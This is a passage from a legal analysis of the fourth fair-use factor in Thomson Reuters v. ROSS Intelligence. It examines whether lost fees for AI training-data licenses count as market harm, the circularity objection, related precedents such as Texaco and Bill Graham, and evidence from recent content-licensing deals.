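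ROSS could argue that the same refusal proves no market was open. ROSS was willing to pay and Thomson Reuters would not sell, so the copying did not deprive Thomson Reuters of a fee from ROSS. If Thomson Reuters had a general policy against licensing its headnotes to competitors, it would have earned no licensing fees from competitors, however many copied. On this argument, Thomson Reuters really wanted to protect its position in legal research, which is a complaint about competition and belongs with the claim about lost subscriptions.

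Both readings can be partly right. Suppose ROSS would have paid up to $500,000 for a license, but Thomson Reuters expected a better-trained ROSS to cost Westlaw $2 million in subscriptions. Thomson Reuters would lose money at any price ROSS would pay, so it would refuse. ROSS valued the headnotes, but the sale would never have happened. Now suppose another developer would also pay $500,000 for the same headnotes, to train software that sorts insurance claims. That product would not cost Westlaw any subscriptions, so Thomson Reuters would probably sell the license.

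If the potential market for training data consists mostly of developers like the second one, the harm to it comes less from ROSS's own copying than from a rule that would let everyone copy. The fourth factor allows a court to count that harm. But the harm depends on those other developers existing, and the public argument contains very little about them beyond Cendali's statement that they would be interested.

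Courts have often protected owners who did not want to sell. In *Salinger v. Random House* (1987), J. D. Salinger objected to a biography that drew heavily on his unpublished letters. He had said he did not intend to publish them, but the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, still counted the effect on their potential market, partly because he had a right to change his mind. In *Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing* (1998), the same court ruled against a trivia book about the television series *Seinfeld*, although the show's producers had shown little interest in publishing trivia books. The court thought copyright should respect that choice. Supporters of Thomson Reuters argued similarly that its refusal to license its material to ROSS did not change the fourth-factor analysis.

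These cases help Thomson Reuters, but neither involved an owner who had refused a request for exactly the license at issue. In *Campbell*, by contrast, the music publisher Acuff-Rose had refused 2 Live Crew permission for its parody, and the Supreme Court did not hold the refusal against the group. Davies cited the case for that point when Judge Bove asked him about bad faith.

Another point in *Campbell*, about licensing markets, could have helped ROSS more. The Court observed that creators are unlikely to license mockery of their own work, and concluded that there is no protected market for such licenses. ROSS might argue that publishers are likewise unlikely to license their best material to a company that hopes to put them out of business, so there is no market for those licenses either.

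The analogy is weak because a parody criticizes the work it copies. An owner who controlled the market for parodies could silence critics. A publisher that refuses to supply a rival does not silence anyone, and the rival can still write its own questions from public judicial opinions.

Whether a court finds a market also depends heavily on how broadly it describes the license. Publishers would probably not sell training data to a company trying to replace them, but they might well sell it to AI developers as a whole. A court will therefore tend to find a market if it considers the broader license, but not if it considers only the narrower one.

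### The payment to LegalEase

After Thomson Reuters declined to license its content, ROSS bought its training memos from LegalEase. Thomson Reuters argued that going to a third party for this content showed bad faith, as Stevens & Lee describe. It also cited the purchase as evidence of a market. Cendali told the judges that ROSS had "paid money to someone else in order to get the material" after failing to get it from Thomson Reuters.

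The payment is good evidence that ROSS would spend money on training data, but weaker evidence that it would pay for headnotes, because it was buying much more than headnotes. Davies told the judges that the graded answers were the key to each memo, since a program also has to learn from wrong answers. The headnotes did not supply wrong answers, so somebody had to find weaker passages and grade them.

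The headnotes were worth roughly the difference between what ROSS paid for the memos and what it would have paid for similar memos written without headnotes. Suppose LegalEase charged $40 for each of the 25,000 memos, or $1 million in all, and would have charged $55 if its writers had drafted the questions from opinions and searched for every passage themselves. The headnotes then saved ROSS $375,000, which is roughly the most it would have paid for a license if the two sets of memos were equally good. The full $1 million would greatly overstate the market for headnotes, because most of it paid for the memo writers' work.

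The saving could also be close to zero. Davies said ROSS could have used any 0.08 percent of the headnotes, which fits its earlier claim that their wording was interchangeable for training. If so, no particular headnote was worth much. But a buyer that cares little about which examples it gets may still pay for a large supply. Thomson Reuters had 28 million headnotes, each already linked to a passage, and few other companies could have offered anything similar.

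That makes Thomson Reuters a plausible seller of training data, had it wanted to sell, and ROSS's purchase from LegalEase shows there was at least one plausible buyer. This is thin evidence of a market, but it is more than many copyright owners have, because ROSS had both asked for a license and paid LegalEase for a product made from the same material.

### Whether one user can make a market

Davies claimed that ROSS was the only company using headnotes for AI. Any company that invents a new use for old material will be in that position for a while. Davies argued that if an owner can then say it would have licensed that use, every defendant faces the same accusation, "Oh, I would have done that."

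He wanted the judges to define the market by the specific use, in this case adapting headnotes into graded memos and training a neural network on them. On rebuttal he cited *Google v. Oracle*, where the Supreme Court had treated Google's Android phone software as part of a "distinct and more advanced market" than Oracle's Java software. ROSS was the only company in a market defined that narrowly, because Thomson Reuters had older AI and used it for something slightly different.

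But a definition this narrow would let almost any developer avoid a finding of market harm. Every AI company prepares its data and builds its models a little differently, so each could say that nobody else was in the market for its particular method. Treating all AI training as one market would be too broad, because it would give an owner a claim to uses that it had never thought of and that no one had ever offered to buy. A market for data to train legal search tools seems a sensible compromise. ROSS, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, which Cendali said had an AI product in 2010, all worked in that field, and a license for it would have been easy to describe.

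Judge Bibas called the market for AI training data "potential", while the AI Coalition for Data Integrity, a group of rights holders that supported Thomson Reuters, called it "established" in its brief. Thomson Reuters had to show only a potential market, which takes less proof. Showing an established one would require evidence of actual deals, many of which came after ROSS had closed.

Judge Bove thought the lawyers were mixing two issues. Cendali had said that ROSS bore the burden of disproving all three harms. Bove answered that which markets count is a "distinct legal question", and that he was not sure anyone bears a burden on it "as opposed to just who's right". Who has the evidence matters only after a court has settled that question. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* also highlights this exchange. The distinction is useful for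 the licensing claim because a defendant that lacks evidence about buyers can still argue that the law should not recognize the market.

### Video Pipeline and the value of something nobody buys

Judge Montgomery-Reeves raised the closest precedent from the Third Circuit itself when she asked Cendali about *Video Pipeline v. Buena Vista Home Entertainment*, a 2003 decision involving Disney. As she remembered it, there was no market for Disney's trailers on their own, but the court still found harm because Disney used the trailers to attract people to its website.

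Video Pipeline supplied movie previews to video stores, including Disney's trailers under license. It later began streaming previews online for retailers. When Disney objected to this use of its trailers, Video Pipeline made its own previews by copying about two minutes from each film. It argued that these previews were fair use and could only help Disney sell movies. The Third Circuit disagreed and upheld an order that stopped the streaming while the case continued.

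On the fourth factor, the court considered Disney's own previews, which are derived from the films, and not just sales of the films themselves. Viewers did not pay to watch the previews, but Disney used them to bring people to its websites, where it could advertise and sell other things. People who watched Video Pipeline's clips had less reason to visit those sites. The court considered this enough because the statute protects the "value" of a work as well as its market.

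Headnotes are like trailers in that nobody buys them separately, but both help to sell something else. *Video Pipeline* therefore gives Thomson Reuters a good answer to ROSS's argument that material without a price has no market. Cendali agreed that the case applied and said that Disney, too, had complained of harm to its own use of its trailers.

Davies replied that *Video Pipeline* was "a reproduction case". Viewers of the copied clips saw scenes from Disney's films, whereas ROSS's customers never saw a headnote. This distinction is fair when the question is whether lawyers left Westlaw. It helps ROSS much less in the training-data market, because the customer there is the developer. ROSS itself needed the headnotes, and it received their substance in the memo questions without paying Thomson Reuters.

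Still, *Video Pipeline* does not go as far as the finding on training data. Disney was already using its previews online when Video Pipeline began streaming competing ones, so the court did not have to consider a business that Disney might start later. The closest equivalent to those previews in ROSS is WestSearch Plus, which Thomson Reuters had built with its headnotes. The precedent thus fits the claim about exclusivity better than the claim about license fees. *Campbell*'s test of what creators would in general develop or license is the better authority for the fees, because Thomson Reuters had never sold such a license and had refused the one company known to have asked for it.

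## The objection that the licensing argument is circular

Critics call the licensing argument circular because it assumes that ROSS's training was not fair use, which is what the court had to decide. Thomson Reuters could lose a license fee only if ROSS needed a license, and ROSS would not need one if the training was fair use. Judges were arguing about this problem long before AI, in cases about photocopied journal articles and old concert posters.

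### The argument step by step

An owner who relies on lost fees argues as follows:

1. The owner could have charged for the use.
2. The copier paid nothing, so the owner lost a fee.
3. A lost fee is harm to the potential market for the work.
4. The use harmed that market, so it was unfair.

The objection adds a premise that the owner has left out:

5. The owner could have charged for the use only if it was not already fair.

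Given the fifth premise, the owner cannot claim the first without assuming the fourth. The conclusion may still be true, but these steps give someone who doubts it no reason to believe it.

Suppose a critic reviews a new novel and quotes 150 words to show that the dialogue is wooden. Section 107 lists criticism among its examples of fair use, but the publisher replies that it would have licensed the quotation for $60. A few cautious newspapers might even pay that to avoid a dispute. If 500 reviewers each quote a passage without paying, the publisher misses out on $30,000. Counting that $30,000 as market harm would make the fourth factor weigh against every reviewer who quotes without paying.

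The licensing argument would also count against parodists and historians, because its first four steps rely on only one fact about the copier, that it did not pay, and this is true of nearly everyone who relies on fair use. An argument that leads to the same result in every case can't help a court tell fair uses from unfair ones. It is most harmful when a court treats the fourth factor as the most important, which Sag criticized Judge Bibas for doing. Sag wrote that the Supreme Court no longer ranks the factors in a rigid order.

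Lost sales do not raise this problem. If the critic posted the whole novel online and sales fell, the publisher could count the lost sales without first deciding whether the posting was lawful. Thomson Reuters could count canceled Westlaw subscriptions in the same way. The circularity objection therefore applies only to the part of the ruling about license fees.

### Texaco and the markets that owners ordinarily license

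The best-known attempt to limit the argument came in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, a 1994 Second Circuit decision. Texaco's research scientists routinely photocopied articles from journals the company subscribed to, and a group of scientific publishers sued. To keep the trial manageable, the two sides agreed to examine one scientist, chosen at random. That scientist, Donald Chickering, had copied eight articles from the *Journal of Catalysis*, mostly to keep in his files.

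The publishers had only weak evidence that the photocopying cost them subscriptions, so the fourth factor depended largely on the fees they could have charged for the copies. Texaco objected that this was circular. Judge Jon Newman, writing for a two-judge majority, agreed that courts could not count every lost fee. He counted only fees from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". The publishers passed that test because many already sold photocopying licenses through the Copyright Clearance Center.

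Newman also denied that giving some weight to lost fees was circular. In his view, the reasoning is circular only if a court treats the possibility of paying as conclusive. A court may consider an unpaid use less fair when there is an easy way to pay and more fair when there is none, provided it also weighs the other factors.

The novel's publisher loses under this test because newspapers do not traditionally pay to quote a few lines in a review. The result is right, but the reason is a little unsatisfying. Newspapers don't pay because everyone assumes that such quotations are free. If publishers had been more aggressive and editors more timid, a market in review quotations might have developed, and its fees would then count under the test.

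Judge Dennis Jacobs made a similar point about circularity in his dissent, writing that "the market will not crystallize unless courts reject the fair use argument". Only a fraction of journal publishers had tried to collect photocopying fees, and he thought the licensing scheme was neither traditional nor reasonable. He would have decided the fourth factor for Texaco. He also saw copying an article for one's own files as a customary part of research.

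Newman's test improves on the unrestricted argument because the owner must show more than the copier's failure to pay. "Traditional" is the least open to the circularity objection of its three terms, since a court can check what people paid for before the dispute began. "Likely to be developed" requires a prediction, and whether AI developers will buy licenses depends partly on whether courts require them to.

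Thomson Reuters cannot rely on a traditional licensing market. The Foundation for American Innovation pointed to the company's discovery responses, which are formal answers given before trial. According to ROSS's citation of them, Thomson Reuters had stated that it never took steps to sell Westlaw content as AI training data. The company therefore needed a court to find that a market was reasonable or likely to develop. In *Texaco*, the publishers could show a working system for collecting fees before any judge ruled. Jacobs's objection thus has more force against the licensing claim in ROSS than it had in *Texaco*, where he made it.

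### Bill Graham and transformative uses

*Texaco* doesn't address uses that are fair even though some people pay for them. A test based on whether customers pay would still count lost fees as harm in those cases. The Second Circuit took up this problem in 2006, in *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley*.

Dorling Kindersley published a 480-page illustrated history of the Grateful Dead with more than 2,000 images. Seven were concert posters and tickets whose copyrights belonged to Bill Graham Archives. The publisher asked for permission, but the two companies could not agree on a fee, and the publisher printed them anyway at a much reduced size. Bill Graham Archives argued that it had an established business licensing its images, so it had lost real fees.

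The court accepted that others paid for such licenses but still found no market harm. The posters had originally advertised concerts, while the book used them as historical evidence on a timeline of the band's career. That made the use transformative, and the court held that an owner cannot take over the market for transformative uses by selling licenses for them. It added that a publisher may pay for some images and still make fair use of others. Otherwise, a publisher's payment to avoid trouble would help prove that everyone has to pay.

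*Bill Graham* avoids the circularity at the fifth premise. The court first asks whether the use has a new purpose. If it does, the court doesn't count the fee, however many people have paid it. The novel's publisher therefore loses even if it regularly sells permissions, because reviewing a novel has a different purpose from telling its story.

Purposes differ by degrees, but a court must either count a lost licensing fee or exclude it. In *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), the defendant recorded television broadcasts and let its clients search them and watch clips. The Second Circuit thought the service was at least somewhat transformative, but still counted Fox's lost licensing revenue and rejected fair use. The court was troubled that clients could watch nearly everything Fox broadcast. A slightly new purpose is evidently not enough to exclude a fee, and neither decision gives a clear rule for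 how new the purpose must be.

Neither decision binds the Third Circuit, but supporters of both sides in ROSS relied on this line of cases. The judges who considered AI licenses in 2025 also relied on it in substance.

### How judges and the Copyright Office treated training licenses in 2025

In June 2025, four months after Judge Bibas's ruling, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on AI training within two days of each other. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic for using their books to train its AI model, Claude. They argued that unlicensed training harmed an emerging market for training licenses. Judge William Alsup was willing to accept that such a market could develop, but held that this made no difference because the market was "not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit".

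Alsup's conclusion depended on what he had already decided about purpose. He considered the training extremely transformative, because the model learned from the books in order to produce new text. Once he had found that use fair in character, the authors had no right to charge for it, and evidence of willing buyers could not help them. (The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed this reasoning.)

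In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors brought a similar claim over Meta's Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed with Alsup about much of the fourth factor, and thought AI output could harm authors by flooding the market with competing books. But he agreed with Alsup about license fees. He reasoned that if the market for licensing the disputed use counted, every fair use plaintiff would have lost a fee. To avoid that result, he held that courts cannot count lost license fees for a transformative use as market harm.

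Chhabria nevertheless expected licensing to play a large part in AI. He thought that if courts required permission for other reasons, the companies would find a way to pay for it. On this reasoning, a court would first find the copying unfair because of some other harm, without needing to count the lost license fees, and developers would then have to buy licenses.

The US Copyright Office took a different position in its May 2025 pre-publication report on generative AI training, though its views on fair use do not bind courts. The Office wrote that training a general-purpose model on a large and varied collection will often be transformative. It also wrote that where developers can get licenses that meet their needs, "unlicensed use will be disfavored under the fourth factor". Where the barriers to licensing are insurmountable, it thought there would be no functioning market to harm, and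 the factor might favor the developer.

Unlike Alsup and Chhabria, the Office thus let lost licensing fees count even when the use is transformative. Its approach is close to Newman's in *Texaco* because it depends on how practical it is to pay for a license. This usefully ties the fourth factor to facts about the market, but Jacobs's objection still applies fully. If a court rules that training is fair use, developers have much less reason to buy licenses, and the market the court was supposed to rely on may shrink or disappear.

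The Third Circuit credited the lost licensing market in ROSS, contrary to the results in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, but its view of the law may not be very different. Alsup and Chhabria excluded lost licensing fees because they thought the training was highly transformative, whereas the panel thought ROSS's use was barely transformative. Alsup had also distinguished ROSS. In a passage that Thomson Reuters's academic supporters later quoted, he described its product as "a competing AI tool for finding court opinions" and noted that it was not generative. A judge who followed his reasoning could accept a licensing claim against ROSS and reject one against Anthropic.

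The Office's reasoning is harder to apply to ROSS. ROSS could argue that it had no functioning market because Thomson Reuters had refused it a license. But the Office was writing about kinds of work that are generally hard to license, and one owner's refusal to deal with one rival is a weaker basis for that argument. A court would have to decide whether the market was closed to legal search companies as a group or only to ROSS.

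### The briefs for and against ROSS

Copyright scholars Edward Lee, Matthew Sag, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Rebecca Tushnet supported ROSS in the *Brief of Copyright Law Professors as Amici Curiae in Support of Appellant* (2025). According to IPWatchdog's *Amici Back AI Company’s Third Circuit Appeal of Summary Judgment* (2025), they called Judge Bibas's fair use analysis "unsound" and noted that he had ruled before *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, which both found AI training highly transformative. They also argued that ROSS had copied the headnotes to train a model, a different purpose from summarizing opinions for researchers.

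That argument is about the first factor, but it would also have answered the claim of a lost fee. If training is a new purpose, *Bill Graham* excludes the market for training licenses, so the professors did not need to argue separately that the market was imaginary. IPWatchdog quotes a blunter version from another brief for ROSS: noninfringing uses "cannot be infringing, even if they affect the market for the work". This is true, but it helps only after a court has decided that the use is noninfringing.

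The Foundation for American Innovation called the licensing argument circular because a license to train defines the market by the practice in dispute. It argued that Thomson Reuters could not invent such a market after the fact and then claim harm to it. The foundation recognized only markets for the owner's expression, so it would count fees for publishing articles in a course packet or a portrait on a magazine cover, but not fees for private training, which it saw as a charge for a method of building software.

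This rule would be easy to apply, since a court would only need to check what the finished product shows its users. But it is hard to reconcile with *Texaco*, which the Foundation cited as an example of a proper licensing market. Chickering published nothing and kept his photocopies in a filing cabinet at work, yet the court still counted the licensing fees. The Foundation could reply that Chickering copied the articles to read them, while ROSS's program only extracted patterns from the memos. That difference is real, but it concerns the purpose of the copying, not whether the copying was public.

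The point about methods also seems overstated. ROSS could have used the same training method on questions written from the opinions without Thomson Reuters's permission. The license it lacked was for copying particular wording, so the fee would not have been for machine learning in general. The Foundation's worry makes more sense when a developer cannot get comparable material elsewhere, because the owner of the only usable text can in practice charge for the method too.

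The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025), a digital rights group, filed a brief supporting ROSS with two library associations, the Internet Archive, and others. They based their argument on copyrightability and the factual nature of headnotes, not on license fees. But their argument shows that the first step also assumes the owner holds a copyright in whatever it wants to license.

The libraries and their allies illustrated this with a headnote for *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the Supreme Court's 1964 libel decision. Westlaw's version differed from the Court's sentence by only four words. By their count, 1,117 cases on Westlaw had cited the passage, and LexisNexis had picked the same language for its own headnote. A developer might pay for a file of such headnotes to avoid having to find the passages. The payment would show that the file is useful, but not that copyright covers it. The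 libraries and their allies did not know whether this headnote was among the 2,243 in the judgment. The panel decided separately whether those 2,243 were original, so Thomson Reuters did not have to use the value of a license to prove that it owned something.

Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues (2025), in *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors*, denied that Judge Bibas's reasoning was circular. They accepted that circularity is a real danger when an owner points only to the fee the defendant did not pay, since every infringement plaintiff can do that. But they argued that evidence of a wider market for the same kind of use removes the danger, and they cited recent deals between AI developers and content owners as such evidence.

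Their closest precedent was *Ringgold v. Black Entertainment Television* (1997), about a television episode that showed Faith Ringgold's story quilt as part of the set. Ringgold had identified a potential market for licensing her quilts to film and television, and gave an example of a request she had turned down. The Second Circuit saw nothing circular in considering that market. The case is useful to Thomson Reuters because it had also turned down a request. But the court sent the case back without finally deciding whether the use was fair. It also thought the show had used the quilt as decoration, much as a buyer would, so it had little reason to exclude the licensing fee as payment for a new purpose.

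Aistars and colleagues also relied on *TVEyes*, where the court inferred that the defendant should have been willing to pay Fox because its service was successful. This inference is less reassuring, because any copier with enough paying customers, including a profitable publisher of parodies, can afford a license, and its own success would then count as evidence of the market it harmed.

Evidence of other people's deals is better than evidence of one missing fee, but it is still partly circular. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a court will rule that its training is not fair use, and that losing would cost it $1 million. Ignoring legal fees, it should pay up to $400,000 for a license. If ten developers reason this way, the owner can show a market worth up to $4 million, although each developer thinks its training is probably fair use. A clear ruling for the developers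 would end that demand. A court that treats the deals as proof that developers need permission would therefore be relying on the developers' uncertainty about how it will rule.

Some deals are better evidence because the buyer would pay even if it didn't need a license to train on the content. A developer may want clean files, regular updates or access to material behind a paywall. Its payment shows that the content has value for training, but part of the price is for delivery and service, and the owner can still charge for those whether or not the copying is fair use.

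Thomson Reuters's supporters also had to address *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. Aistars and colleagues distinguished them by arguing that generative models have many uses, whereas ROSS's program had only one, competing with Westlaw. The AI Coalition for Data Integrity went further and argued that both judges had misapplied the Supreme Court's *Warhol* decision. The first argument is more modest and closer to what the panel held. It also concedes a good deal, because it suggests that the licensing fee counts against ROSS because of what ROSS built, regardless of what other developers were paying for training data.

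### Whether the Third Circuit avoids the circle

The panel has a good answer to the circularity objection. It found that ROSS used the material "for a highly similar purpose", in Montgomery-Reeves's words, and that finding does not depend on any lost fee. It therefore gives a court an independent reason to think that an owner may charge for the use, so the court can consider the lost fee without assuming that the use was unfair.

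The answer works only if owners may charge for any use that is not transformative, which is not always true. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court held that recording television programs at home to watch later was fair use, even though people watched the recordings for the same reason as everyone else watched the programs, and the studios could in principle have charged them for recording. ROSS is a much less sympathetic defendant than a family with a video recorder, because it was a business copying to build a commercial product. Still, a finding that a use is not transformative is strong evidence, but not proof, that the owner may charge for it.

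Reasoning in this order also makes the licensing harm less important than it looks, because the first factor largely decides whether the lost fee counts. Under *Bill Graham*, a court disregards the fee if the use is highly transformative. Otherwise, almost any owner with a plausible buyer can claim it, and it then weighs against the defendant for much the same reason as the first factor. The lost fee could carry independent weight if the owner proved how large the market was.

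The panel judged ROSS's purpose largely by its finished product, even though the license would have covered an earlier step. Sterne Kessler, a law firm, had anticipated this in June, when it read the judges' questions as skepticism that a system with the same end function as the original could be fair use. Judging by end function makes sense when the concern is a rival product, but it works less well for a market in training data, because two developers can buy identical licenses, run identical training and sell very different products.

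Copyright owners are less likely to license uses that clearly fall within their own markets. Thomson Reuters would have little reason to refuse a license to a developer whose software sorts insurance claims. But sorting claims is a different purpose from helping lawyers find law, so a court might well call the use transformative and not count the lost license fee as market harm. A court would count the lost fee from a rival search engine, which has the same purpose as Westlaw, but Thomson Reuters would probably refuse to license that use, as it refused ROSS.

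Some buyers may fall in between, such as a company building a legal search tool for a country that Westlaw does not serve. Its purpose would be close enough to Westlaw's for the fee to count, and it would take few of Westlaw's customers. Evidence about such buyers would best support a licensing claim.

The licensing finding is also fragile because it depends heavily on the finding about purpose. If the full court reheard the case and decided that training a search engine is a substantially new purpose, it would have a strong reason to exclude the license fee, but the evidence that law firms left Westlaw would remain.

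A court could avoid most of these difficulties by setting aside the unpaid license fee while it decides whether the use was fair. It would consider the purpose of the use, the amount taken and any customers the owner lost, and the copier would need a license only if the use was unfair on those grounds. This approach would very probably have led to the same judgment in ROSS, since the panel also credited harm to Westlaw itself. It would matter more to an owner who lost no customers to the developer, because the unpaid fee might then be the only harm the owner could show.

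## Proving that a market for training data exists

An owner who asks a court to count lost license fees needs evidence that developers would have paid them. Thomson Reuters won with very little evidence, because Judge Bibas held the gaps against ROSS. Another court may want proof that a market exists or, under the *Texaco* limit, is likely to develop. The owner can offer signed licenses, reported prices, collective licensing schemes, requests for permission or an expert's estimate. The developer can often use the same material to argue that there is no such market. Far more of this evidence exists now than when ROSS closed in 2021, but most of it concerns news, books and music.

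### Signed licenses

The AI Coalition for Data Integrity told the Third Circuit in a November 2025 brief that ROSS had undermined an "established licensing market" for training data. The Writers Guild of America West, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Yelp and ten other organizations signed the brief. The Coalition wrote that its members already license data for AI training and that the income is growing, but it did not name a license, a buyer or a price. A general statement by sellers about their own sales is weak evidence for a court. Some of the signatories represent musicians or medical illustrators, whose licenses would show little about the demand for headnotes.

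The Coalition wrote that Thomson Reuters "may, if it so chooses" license its datasets for AI, which fits a potential market, but later wrote that the company has "a well-established licensing practice for its data". These descriptions are hard to reconcile. Thomson Reuters may well license data for other purposes, but according to ROSS, the company had never tried to sell Westlaw content for AI training.

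Aistars and colleagues gave the court actual examples, which are more useful. Two of them clearly involve payment for content. Google agreed to pay Reddit $60 million a year, and the academic publisher Wiley reported $40 million in AI licensing revenue for its 2025 fiscal year. The legal examples are closer to the subject of ROSS but are weaker evidence. LexisNexis and Harvey, a legal AI company, agreed to combine AI with legal content, and Thomson Reuters formed a partnership with Icertis and Accenture to improve legal workflows, but as the professors describe them, neither arrangement clearly includes training a model. The professors also listed a grant that two legal projects won to explore AI tools, which doesn't seem to have involved buying content.

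Litigants need to distinguish training licenses from retrieval licenses. A training license lets a developer train a model on text before anyone uses the product. A retrieval license lets the product look up an article after a user asks a question, then summarize or quote it. A newspaper can sell either right without the other, and retrieval resembles the old business of selling articles for republication. ROSS didn't show headnotes to its users, so a retrieval license is poor evidence of the market that ROSS allegedly harmed.

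Many of the large news deals cover both training and the use of content in AI products. Amazon can train its models on *New York Times* content and show summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa, according to Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025). Meta can train on News Corp's archives and use its current articles in AI products, according to The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-year AI deal with News Corp*. Wiley's $23 million contract, reported by Fortune (2024), covers only training. The table compares these three deals with Reddit's, using the Amazon price from TheWrap's *New York Times Seals $20 Million AI Deal With Amazon* and the Reddit price from Quartz (2026).

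| Seller | Buyer | Payment | Term | Licensed use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | Meta | Up to $50 million a year | At least three years, from 2026 | Training on archives; current articles in AI products | The Decoder |
| *The New York Times* | Amazon | $20 million to $25 million a year | Several years, from 2025 | Training; summaries and excerpts | TheWrap |
| Reddit | Google | About $60 million a year | – | Training Gemini models | Quartz |
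| Wiley | Not named | $23 million | – | Training on previously published academic and professional books | Fortune |

The Wiley contract is better evidence of a training-data market than OpenAI's larger contract with News Corp, because its whole price is for training. The five-year News Corp contract, worth more than $250 million, was still the largest disclosed deal when Quartz reviewed prices in May 2026. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* lists other training licenses: HarperCollins licensed books to Microsoft, and Warner, Universal and Sony each licensed music to the start-up Klay.

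AI companies buy some licenses partly to end or avoid lawsuits. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* ended its suit against OpenAI with a deal in May 2026, according to a list of deals kept by the trade site Everything-PR. The same list shows that News Corp, *The New York Times*, CNN and Reddit license content to one AI company while suing another. These licenses are good evidence that they are willing to sell, but some buyers may be paying extra to avoid being sued.

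All the deals in the table date from 2024 or later. A court can treat them as evidence that a market was likely to develop, but the evidence is stronger for news archives than for headnotes. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) counted 91 deals by June 2026 and mentions a company that paid for a database of dog barks. Citing all 91 deals would show that AI developers buy data, but a copyright owner also has to show that they would buy data like its own.

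### Reported prices

Prices are harder to document than licenses. The *Wall Street Journal* article, as republished by To Vima, attributes the Amazon figure to unnamed people familiar with the deal. Neither Meta nor News Corp has published the financial terms of their contract, according to Mediaweek's *Meta to pay News Corp up to US$50m a year* (2026). When Meta signed seven publishers in December 2025, Digiday could not establish whether it was paying lump sums or paying by use. A public dataset, *Major AI Training Data Deals (2020–2025)*, lists many sums as undisclosed. The prices that reach the press are probably higher than average, because a $50 million contract is more likely to be reported than a $50,000 one.

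How a developer pays also affects what the price shows. Neil Vogel, chief executive of the magazine publisher People Inc., called its contract with OpenAI "all you can eat" and its contract with Microsoft "a la carte", according to Digiday's timeline of 2025 deals. A pay-per-use price shows what a developer will pay for the content it uses. A lump sum covers a whole collection, including material the developer may never use, so dividing it by the number of items can give a very misleading price per item.

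An average price per headnote doesn't show how large the market is without evidence of how many buyers there are and how much each wants. If Thomson Reuters licensed all 28 million headnotes for $28 million, the average price would be $1, and the 2,243 headnotes in the judgment would be worth $2,243. ROSS could then argue that the harm was trivial. Thomson Reuters could reply that it would never sell so few headnotes at that rate, because the negotiation alone would cost more. Both arguments would have some merit, but regardless of which is stronger, the fourth factor requires the court to consider many developers copying in the same way.

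A large payment may still be small next to the owner's main business. The *Journal* calculated that Amazon's annual payment equals nearly 1 percent of the *Times*'s 2024 revenue. An owner with similar figures could show that a market for training data exists, but would find it harder to show that losing that market would discourage it from producing such work. If the owner also lost 5 percent of its subscribers to developers' products, the lost subscribers would probably matter more.

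### Collective licenses

In a collective license, one body grants permission on behalf of many owners, usually at standard rates. The Copyright Clearance Center, whose photocopying licenses helped the publishers win *Texaco*, added AI rights in 2024 to the annual license it sells to companies. This is useful evidence of a market because a buyer can get permission without approaching each publisher. But the license covers AI use inside the buyer's own organization, not training a product for sale to the public, so ROSS could not have relied on it to build a commercial search engine.

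The number of subscribers can also overstate demand for AI rights. Suppose a drug company has paid $50,000 a year for photocopying rights, and the licensing body adds AI rights without raising the price. If the company renews, that does not show that it would pay anything for the AI rights, or even that it knew about them. Sales of a separately priced AI license would be much better evidence.

The absence of a collective license is weak evidence against a market for headnotes. Collective licensing is most useful when many owners each hold a few works, but Thomson Reuters owns all the Westlaw headnotes and could license them itself. For novels or photographs, a developer could reasonably cite the lack of a collective license as a reason to doubt that a market would develop soon.

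### Requests and refusals

A developer's request for a license, like the one ROSS made, shows that at least one buyer was interested. Requests from several unrelated developers are stronger evidence if they came before the dispute began and named a price. Records of those requests are worth keeping even if the owner turned everyone down. But a developer that asks for "access" to a database may mainly want the delivery and service that come with a license, and it may stop asking if it can get the same text elsewhere.

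A single refusal to license doesn't show whether a market exists. HarperCollins let its authors choose whether to join its AI deal, and the comedy writer Daniel Kibblesmith declined, posting that he would probably do it "for a billion dollars". If most authors felt that way, there would be no practical market at any price a developer would pay, but if only a few did, the developer could train on other books. A developer that wants to argue that no market exists therefore needs to know how many owners refused and at what price.

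An owner's internal policies may be better evidence than its letters to applicants. A memo telling staff never to license editorial content for AI would support the developer, while one that set a price but excluded competitors would support the owner by showing that other buyers could get a license. Amazon's deal with the *Times* does not include Wirecutter, the newspaper's product recommendation site, so an owner can evidently license some content for AI and withhold the rest.

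### Expert valuation

When there are no comparable sales, a party can ask an expert to estimate what a license would have cost. One method is to adjust the prices of known deals. The expert might start with the $25 million a year in the Amazon contract and estimate how much of it pays for training. At 20 percent, the training license is worth $5 million a year, and at 80 percent it is worth $20 million. The reported terms don't show which is closer. The expert would then have to adjust the result for the difference between newspaper articles and headnotes, which is even more of a guess.

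A second method estimates how much the developer saved by not making the material itself. Under the invented LegalEase prices, ROSS's saving would be $375,000. The saving is an upper limit on the license price only if the developer's own material would have been equally good. The expert could test this by training the program on each set.

Experts in damages trials also estimate a price by imagining a negotiation between a willing buyer and a willing seller. This works well enough when a court has already found infringement and needs a figure, but it is unsuitable for proving that a market exists because it assumes that both sides would have agreed. Thomson Reuters was not a willing seller to ROSS, and an expert who assumes otherwise ignores one of ROSS's best arguments. The estimate is more useful if other evidence shows that Thomson Reuters would have sold to someone else.

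### The Bartz settlement as a price

The best-known figure in this area is about $3,000 per book, from the settlement of *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Judge Alsup had held in 2025 that training on books was fair use, but left for trial the authors' claims over copies Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for 482,460 works. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, of the federal trial court for northern California, approved the settlement on July 20, 2026, in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

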